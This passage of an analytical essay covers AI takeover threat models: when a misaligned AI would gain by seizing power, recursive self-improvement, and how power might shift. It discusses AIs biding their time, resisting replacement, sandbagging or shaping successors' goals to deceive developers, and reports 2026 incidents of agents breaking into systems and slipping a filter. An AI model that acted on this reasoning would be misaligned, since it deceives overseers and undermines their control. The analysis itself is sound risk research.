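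On this view, an AI would have to act quickly or not at all. For example, it might expect its share from trade to fall to 0.3, and have a 50% chance of taking over this year but only a 10% chance next year. It would gain by attacking this year, because 50% is above the 32% threshold, but not next year, because 10% is below it.

Finnveden also gave reasons why a sudden change might be violent. Handing over a lot of power quickly is hard even when everyone is willing, because each side would want to keep enough force to protect its part of the deal. The AI would also benefit from surprise, but it can't easily plan a surprise attack while negotiating openly. Another participant pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on people learning to align AI, because a system might be in just as much of a hurry if it expected the next generation of AI to have goals it disliked.

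Barnett first replied that the argument assumed a united bloc of misaligned AI systems, which he doubts will form. When Finnveden pressed him on how power could change hands peacefully within a few years, Barnett accepted that rigid institutions can leave those who get a bad deal feeling that a coup is their only choice. But he thought existing institutions were probably flexible enough, and he wasn't yet convinced that the threat of replacement would matter enough. For example, an AI could campaign for its own rights instead.

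That last suggestion seems weak for an AI that expects to lose its position within months, since political campaigns often take decades. It is more plausible for an AI that cares about some outcome in the world and doesn't mind who brings it about. Such an AI might accept replacement if it could first secure part of what it wanted.

Being in a hurry also isn't enough by itself to make seizing power worthwhile. Developers already replace their models quickly, but a model with a 1% chance of taking over would gain nothing by trying in any row of the table. The exception is an AI that expects to be deleted and to get nothing from cooperating. Its share from trade is 0, so its threshold is 0, and any chance of success makes trying worthwhile unless the AI minds failing or dislikes seizing power as a method.

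### Legal rights as an incentive

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using private law to give AI systems something to lose. They argue that people and misaligned AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If people leave the AI alone, it gains by disempowering them before they change their minds, and it has even more reason to attack if they plan to shut it down. People likewise do better by attacking the AI, whether or not it plans to attack them.

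Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. Contracts would allow people and AI systems to make many small exchanges, none of which requires much trust. An AI that attacked would then lose all its future trade. In the worked example, raising the AI's share from 0.3 to 0.8 would lift the threshold from 32% to 84%.

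Another reason Barnett favours legal rights for AI systems is that he thinks a shared grievance, such as exclusion from the legal system, might unite them against people.

But rights could also make a takeover easier. An AI that owns money can rent computers and pay people to work for it. Suppose an AI without rights has a share of 0.3 and a 20% chance of success. It doesn't attack, because it would need a chance above 32% to gain by attacking. If legal rights raised its share to 0.8 and its chance of success to 90%, it would gain by attacking. Whether rights make people safer therefore depends on whether the AI's share or its chance of success grows faster, and nobody has measured either.

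The proposal also relies on people having something that AI systems would rather buy than take. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but the stronger party could still gain more by stealing. If an AI could earn $100 a year from a farmer's field but only $10 from trading with the farmer, it would need some other reason not to take the field.

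Legal rights are promises that governments could break, so the commitment problem applies to them too. One of Barnett's readers noted that groups with military power have often expropriated groups with property, which may then decide to acquire military power themselves. Another dismissed AI rights as "just giving up", arguing that a legal system can't work when some citizens are vastly superior to the rest.

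An AI would also need to believe that the other party would keep its promise. A developer might offer to spend money on a model's goals after retiring it, but the model would have little reason to trust a company that had often lied to it in tests. Finnveden has since written a draft honesty policy meant to make communication with AI systems credible.

AI systems might uphold property law because they would need it to deal with one another. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by computer emulations of human minds. He warned that human property might be safe only while that economy stayed stable, and that a typical emulation might experience a thousand years in one of ours. If the legal order had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing in each of those years, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting through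 one of ours. Barnett doubts that AI systems will think so much faster than people, since developers can often trade speed for better answers and tend to do so for important decisions.

Even a stable legal order protects people only from what it forbids. One reader suggested that AI systems might bribe politicians to legalise unlimited heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor until the seas boiled. Barnett considered this scenario both violent and unlawful, so he didn't count it as a peaceful outcome. The reader then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying.

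## How fast could AI systems improve themselves, and would they choose to?

A bargain between people and AI systems would be much easier to keep if the balance of strength between them changed slowly. The speed of that change depends partly on how fast the abilities of AI systems grow. Human careers offer almost no evidence about this, so writers on foom, the idea that an AI system could improve itself very rapidly, have looked at longer stretches of history. In 2026 they also got some measurements from inside an AI company.

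### Economic growth and the evolution of the brain

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about foom in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson started from the history of the world economy, which by his rough estimates doubled every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialised. Each shift made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast. Another shift of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence was a likely cause of such a shift.

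Hanson's figures are weak evidence that growth can speed up enormously, since they cover only two shifts and nobody kept accounts for most of the period. They also give little support to the idea that one AI system would race ahead of everyone else. Farming and industry each grew out of thousands of small inventions, which other people copied, bought or improved. Hanson expected progress in AI to be spread out in the same way. To pull far ahead, a single project would have to improve faster than the rest of the world combined, which would also have AI.

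Yudkowsky thought we should look at the evolution of human brains instead of the economy, because people's brains stayed roughly the same throughout economic history. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, and human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzees' brains but have much the same parts. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. A fairly small change in the design of a mind can therefore make a vast difference to what it can do.

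He also thought that AI could improve faster than the history of evolution suggests. Natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as the brains improved, whereas an AI system that does AI research would get better at that research as it improved itself.

The evolution of the human brain is better evidence of how much power intelligence can bring than of how quickly it can bring it. Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, started farming about 12,000 years ago and industrialised in roughly the last 250 years. For most of our history, people with brains like ours had little more power than other large animals, because they had to accumulate knowledge over thousands of generations. AI systems may not need as long, since developers train them on much of what people have written.

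Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's analogy in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. An ape slightly better at engineering would have had few extra offspring, so changes that would have made apes much better at it could go unused for millions of years. When selection began to favour related skills, ability rose abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early, and each system should be only somewhat better than the one before.

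Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by historical standards. He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

His reply seems strongest for abilities that developers deliberately measure and train. It is weaker for abilities that appear as a side effect of training for something else, because nobody would have already made the easy improvements. AI companies now test their models on AI research, so they are trying to improve, step by step, the ability that matters most for foom. That makes a sudden jump from apelike to human ability less likely, but small steps could still come faster and faster if each improved the research behind the next.

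### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers often describe this loop with a simple equation. Suppose that the quality of AI software, *Q*, depends on all the research effort that has gone into it so far, *E*:

*Q* = *E*^*r*

Quality here means efficiency, so software of twice the quality reaches the same ability with half the computing power. The number *r* measures how much quality improves as total research effort grows. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles quality. If *r* is 0.5, doubling quality takes four times the total effort.

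Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and supply effort in proportion to their quality. Each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI systems have become twice as good in the meantime, so they supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

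| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, by 2026, better algorithms had made it 700 times cheaper to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That is close to ten doublings (about nine and a half) in seven years, and companies were also hiring many more researchers and buying many more chips during that time.

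So an *r* above 1 isn't enough for foom, because the starting speed matters as much as whether progress accelerates. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold improvement takes over three years. If the first doubling took one month, the same improvement would take about six months, which is much closer to what people mean by foom.

With *r* at 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 20.5 months. Real software can't become infinitely good, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. The model assumes that the amount of hardware is fixed, that *r* stays the same however good the software gets, and that only research effort is in short supply.

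Another hidden assumption is that AI systems can use each improvement immediately, when in practice developers have to train a new model before it can help with research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of each cycle of improvement the "generation time", and shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. For example, if every generation took three months and improved on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, software would be 64 times better after nine months. But it would never become infinitely good, and people would have three months between generations to notice what was happening.

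### What is the return on research?

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI studied the history of several kinds of software and estimated *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for programs that recognise images, with wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on this work in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought and concluded that AI systems able to do all AI research could plausibly set off accelerating progress without any new hardware. Davidson puts *r* between about 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end of that range and 0.6 times as long at the high end.

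Cunningham and colleagues estimate a closely related number, which they call the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take efficiency to have tripled each year, and staff and experimental computing to have roughly tripled too, so

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They mention other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the answer is quite sensitive to them. One estimate has efficiency growing tenfold each year, which would give a return of about 2.1. Growth of 2.5 times a year would give about 0.8. A forecaster could therefore predict a loop that accelerates sharply or one that fizzles out, depending on which estimate they picked from the same literature.

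All these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research. Nobody knows whether the same return would hold if AI systems did it. They might exhaust the kinds of improvement they are good at, or find kinds that people had missed.

### What could hold the loop back

AI research needs computing power to test ideas. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only about 10% on final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI systems proposed ten times as many ideas without more chips to test them on, most of the ideas would have to wait. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and so need fewer. Economists have tried to measure how far skilled labour can replace experimental computing in AI research, but their results are inconclusive.

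Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. Once *A* is larger than *T*, further improvements to the algorithms do nothing until *T* increases. Cunningham and colleagues think the real situation is less extreme, and that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale simply because their companies kept scaling up.

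AI systems could speed up one part of AI development but not another. Suppose that training a model takes two necessary steps, each using half the computing power. Even if AI cut the computing power needed for one step to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the step that AI can't improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may pick very quickly at first and then have little left to do.

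A spurt could also be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster or proving theorems. They might become extremely good at raising their own scores on such tasks without becoming much better at running a company or negotiating a treaty. But narrow progress can lead to broader improvements. An AI system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them with nearly everything.

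### Was the loop strong enough in September 2026?

The simple model assumes that doubling the quality of AI software doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how strong the link would have to be. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more staff or chips. It happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

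- the return to research
- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and the effect of algorithms on ability at 6.5. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The effect of ability on research effort then has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

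Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point increases research effort by 15%, those points roughly double it, which is just enough to keep progress from slowing. If each point adds less, effort less than doubles and progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At 9%, doubling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

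They call this a rough calculation, and its weak inputs could make the result too high or too low. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up an experiment that is waiting for chips. But 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest points could be worth considerably more than the early ones.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, mainly because it has let outsiders look. Anthropic says its staff first wrote code by hand, then used chatbots for short snippets, and then used agents that write whole files. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

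The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report reproduced by Willison (2026). Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving, because the spending may go to work that turns out not to matter, and the quarter of the work that a system leads may be the easiest quarter.

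Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the overall pace of AI progress. A company reaches it when AI models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that the available signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two.

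METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) superseded that finding about three months later, on 5 November. METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

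METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

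METR's estimate warrants caution for several reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Part of Anthropic's gain might therefore have come from catching up with its rivals. METR also warned that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Most of the benchmarks also use tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest.

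Readers can't check much of this themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

The employees' own estimates are far higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had answered quickly in informal polls. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, citing small samples and poorly framed questions.

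If the answers were accurate, they would matter for Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. A doubling of productivity between two models would meet their 15% condition if the newer model scored less than about five points higher on the index. But someone who finishes her own tasks 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by that much, and the unreleased models' scores aren't public.

The pace of progress could also double even if the loop can't sustain itself. If a company gave its researchers a tool that doubled their speed but never improved, progress would be twice as fast from then on but wouldn't keep accelerating. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to see AI's contribution growing quickly enough to speed up progress without more staff or chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it said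 it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

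The filing is hard to interpret as evidence because a company selling shares has a reason to advertise fast progress and a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. Both would push it towards announcing the threshold early. But waiting for proof risks announcing it too late, because benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to spot one in time.

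Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that progress is fast and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On balance, the evidence supports a real acceleration at one leading company, with AI probably the largest contributor. This falls well short of the foom that Yudkowsky described, since even at twice the old pace Anthropic would need a year to do two years' work.

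### Would an AI system want to improve itself?

All these models treat AI systems as tools that do research whenever they can. An AI system with its own goals might be able to choose whether to improve itself, and people usually assume it would. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simple reason, an instance of instrumental convergence: whatever you want, you can probably get more of it by becoming smarter.

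Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that improvement would be risky for the AI too. People worry about building a more capable system because they don't know how to make sure it shares their goals, and an AI system that builds a more capable successor has the same problem. If it wants to prove theorems and its successor wants something else, the successor may switch it off or take its computers. A system that understood this might choose not to improve itself. Salib's argument explains slow progress by preference, in this case the preference of an AI system that could improve faster but decides against it.

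Salib argues that an AI system that modifies itself might end up with different goals, just as a separate successor might have different goals. The modified system wouldn't want to change back, so the original would have to predict a change in goals in advance. That would probably require a thorough understanding of how its own internal numbers produce its behaviour.

The force of the argument depends on how much the AI system stands to gain. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of what it wants as it is, 5 units if an improved version shares its goals, and nothing if the improved version doesn't. It gains from the improvement if the chance of keeping its goals is above 20%. If the improvement would raise 1 unit only to 1.25, the chance has to be above 80%. (These numbers are invented.)

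Foom would take many rounds of self-improvement, and each round could change the AI system's goals. If the goals had a 90% chance of surviving each round, they would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten. A careful AI system might therefore make one or two large improvements and then stop, which would produce a burst of progress rather than an intelligence explosion.

One reply is that a system capable enough to improve itself may also be capable enough to pass on its goals. Salib said on a Lawfare podcast that the danger from recursive self-improvement would be somewhat lower if AI systems understood its risks before they could do it. The danger would return once they learnt how to control what their successors want. AI systems already do some research on how to control AI, as in the experiment with nine Claude agents described earlier, so the period in which these risks deter them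 could be short. Simple goals might also be easier to pass on than goals as complicated as ours.

Many improvements also don't change an AI system's goals. It could rent more computers, run more copies, write itself better tools or find a faster way to do the same calculations. None of these requires retraining, and some could make it much more powerful. Salib's argument applies mainly to changes in how a system thinks, so it may be a reason to expect slower growth in intelligence but not much slower growth in power.

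AI systems will presumably differ in how much they care about protecting their goals, and some may have no settled goals to protect. If ten systems could improve themselves and nine held back, the tenth would soon be the most capable, and the other nine's caution wouldn't have slowed progress at the frontier much.

The most serious problem for Salib's argument is that companies, not AI systems, currently decide whether to train successors, and they will do so for their own reasons even if a model would rather not have one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that "closing the loop" on AI research is the company's core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

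If a developer is going to replace an AI system no matter what the system does, holding back no longer protects the system's goals, and in the example above even a small chance of passing them on is better than nothing. A system that does much of the research could try to influence its replacement by doing poor work on purpose or by training the new model to share its goals. This might be hard to catch. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy quoted in Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when AI agents produce work faster than anyone can check it. So the fear of being replaced might slow self-improvement in an AI system that controls its own development, but it could give a system that doesn't have that control a reason to deceive its developers.

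### The training pauses of August and September 2026

People still decide when to train new models. They also select the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026).

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Cybernews reports that OpenAI isolated the files that stored the models involved and delayed related training. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, the company stopped one kind of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier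 training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a supposedly isolated training run got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence that AI progress doesn't yet run by itself. Managers at two leading companies decided to stop training, and it stopped, even though the companies were in a close race and had strong commercial reasons to continue. In terms of the feedback model, people can still interrupt the loop between one generation and the next.

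The pauses are weaker evidence that people will slow down before something goes wrong. Each followed an incident, and those with a known length lasted weeks. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the old pace in October, after Anthropic's own pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

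Outsiders can also slow progress, sometimes unintentionally. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chips for experiments, whatever AI systems or their developers wanted.

OpenAI could stop its training runs because it controlled the computers they ran on. If an AI system had copied itself to computers elsewhere and continued its research there, OpenAI's managers could not have stopped it just by deciding to.

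## Does the speed of AI progress settle the speed at which power changes hands?

The speed of AI progress does not determine how quickly power changes hands, because either can be fast while the other is slow. AI systems could improve steadily for twenty years, and people could still lose control of them in a week. Or a company could build a vastly superhuman system next year, and hospitals, banks and armies could take decades to hand their decisions over to it.

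| Progress in AI | Power changes hands suddenly | Power changes hands gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A system improves within weeks and takes over before people can respond. | Superhuman systems exist, but people and institutions adopt them slowly. |
| Gradual | One project builds up a large lead, or a system waits until it can win. | People hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time. |

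Most people who worry about foom imagine fast AI progress and a sudden transfer of power. That would require a strong feedback loop in AI research, and the system would also have to turn its new abilities into power quickly. Humans gained power fastest by capturing structures that other people had built, and an AI system might do the same with existing computers, bank accounts and weapons. If it had to build its own factories first, the transfer could take years even if its abilities had grown enormously in a month.

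### A large lead during slow progress

Many people who expect gradual AI progress also expect a balance of power. They argue that a project could get far ahead only by inventing more than the rest of the world combined, and that its rivals would copy it or unite against it. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, where "soft" means slow. He accepted Paul Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project or AI system would become able to take over the world.

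Kokotajlo argues from military history. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If all of Germany in 1939 had appeared in 1910, for example, he would have given it about a 90% chance against everyone else combined. When progress runs faster, a shorter lead gives the same advantage:

lead needed, in calendar years = 30 / speed of progress compared with the Industrial Revolution

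At ten times the speed, a three-year lead is enough. At a hundred times, it takes less than four months.

The 30-year figure is a guess, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Beating an army is also easier than controlling a country. American forces had far better weapons than the Taliban, but after twenty years they left Afghanistan and the Taliban returned to power. An AI system that needed people to work for it could have the same problem.

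Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show that a project can lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations is ahead. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leading project keeps 12 a year to itself and the runner-up keeps 10. After five years the leader can use 560 and the runner-up 550, although the leader produced only about a tenth of the total.

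But the runner-up, gaining 110 innovations a year, would reach 560 in only about five weeks. For a three-year lead, the leader would have to hoard 76 a year, more than seven times as many as the runner-up. If nobody published anything, the leader would need only 16 a year to the runner-up's 10 for the same three-year lead. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet", and he notes that his model leaves out the feedback loop, which would widen the gap.

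Whether a lead lasts as AI progress accelerates depends on what causes the acceleration. If each project speeds up by using its own secret AI systems, a runner-up that is a year behind may stay a year behind, and the technology gap will widen because each year brings more progress. If projects speed up by using AI tools that anyone can buy, the runner-up speeds up along with the leader and catches up sooner.

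In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut this lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, though, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It would reach 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### Leaks, spies and imitators

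Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He also argues that spying wouldn't become ten times faster just because research did, since people in ordinary institutions would still be doing it. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

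But the Soviet case may be a poor guide to stolen AI. Soviet scientists who had the bomb's design still had to build the plants to make its fuel. Someone who steals the file that stores a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. One theft could therefore erase most of a lead, at least until the leader trained a better model.

Companies also reveal their methods when they sell products, because rivals can study a product or train their own models on its answers. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could avoid this by relying on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years instead of selling products. He pointed to DeepMind, which was losing its owner roughly a billion dollars a year in 2019.

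Rivals might pool their research instead. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. That is a fair argument that someone would still gain such a lead, but it would matter a great deal to everyone else whether the winner was one company or an alliance of thirty governments.

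### A system that waits

Power can also change hands suddenly even when no project is far ahead. An AI system that expects its chances to improve has a reason to cooperate until it is confident of winning (see the section on trade and seizure). Meanwhile, its visible power grows slowly as it gains customers, computers and responsibility, just as a trustworthy system's would.

Tokugawa Ieyasu did something similar in Japan. He fought the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi in 1584, submitted to him in 1586 and served him for over a decade. Hideyoshi died in 1598, leaving a small child as his heir. About two years later Ieyasu defeated his main rivals at the Battle of Sekigahara, and in 1603 he became shogun, the country's military ruler. Historians can't say how much of this he had planned while Hideyoshi was alive.

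This can happen without any abrupt change in the AI system itself. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is 60% and rises by two percentage points a month, and that it would benefit from attacking once the chance passes 84%. It reaches that threshold after a year, in a month when its abilities grew no faster than usual. It might then wait for better odds.

So years of good behaviour are reassuring only if people would have noticed a system that was biding its time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a system is doing this, and believes that monitors would catch such a system with a probability of 20% each year. A waiting system would get through five years unnoticed about 33% of the time, while a trustworthy one always would (ignoring false alarms). After five quiet years her estimate should fall to

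(0.20 × 0.33) / (0.20 × 0.33 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. If the monitors had no chance of catching it, she should stay at 20%, however long the quiet lasted.

### Fast progress and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will change the world slowly even if its abilities grow quickly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they restated this view in September 2025. They think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that there is a long chain of causes between a new ability and its effect on society. They divide this chain into four stages:

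1. Researchers develop a new ability.
2. Companies build products that use it.
3. Individuals learn to use the products.
4. Organisations and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI doesn't remove most of them. Hospitals still have to worry about malpractice suits, for example, and American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is well known. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the pair's original paper, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades and compares AI with the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and work around the motors, which took many owners a generation.

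Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a technology's deployment from its diffusion, which is how much people use it and what they use it for. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. But almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Figures from 2026 fit this picture fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. The share of firms using AI was expected to reach 22% within six months. If it kept rising by four percentage points every six months, half of all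 firms would use AI after about four years. If it kept growing by the same proportion instead, it would reach half in about two and a half years.

Individuals are ahead of firms in adopting AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people used generative AI in May 2026. Only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of all people, reported using it every day.

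These averages are better evidence about the economy than about control. An AI system that runs much of the research inside one leading company, or part of an army, could become dangerous while most firms still used AI for routine tasks such as writing marketing emails. Bonney and colleagues found adoption rates of 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, so AI use is already concentrated in firms with a lot of money and data. A system that broke the law could also gain power without waiting for customers to adopt it.

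Slow adoption might also slow AI progress itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that each round of progress has to wait for people to deploy the last one widely, because developers need feedback from real use. It also gives the counter-argument that a system that became superhuman at coding might develop general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other work without much feedback.

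Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because they believe the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They also say that many of the limits on AI should be external, so their thesis is partly a recommendation. In the world they describe, power will change hands slowly if people keep those limits in place, but companies and governments may be tempted to remove them to stay competitive.

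### Many small handovers

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which AI progress and the transfer of power are both gradual, and people still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would happen because institutions would no longer need people. The economy currently needs them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend.

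If AI does the work, most of the money now paid in wages goes elsewhere. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, so each manager has a good reason to hand a few more decisions to AI. Early signs may be misleading, since in one model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

States face similar pressures. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments that need to tax them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. Culture also loses a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

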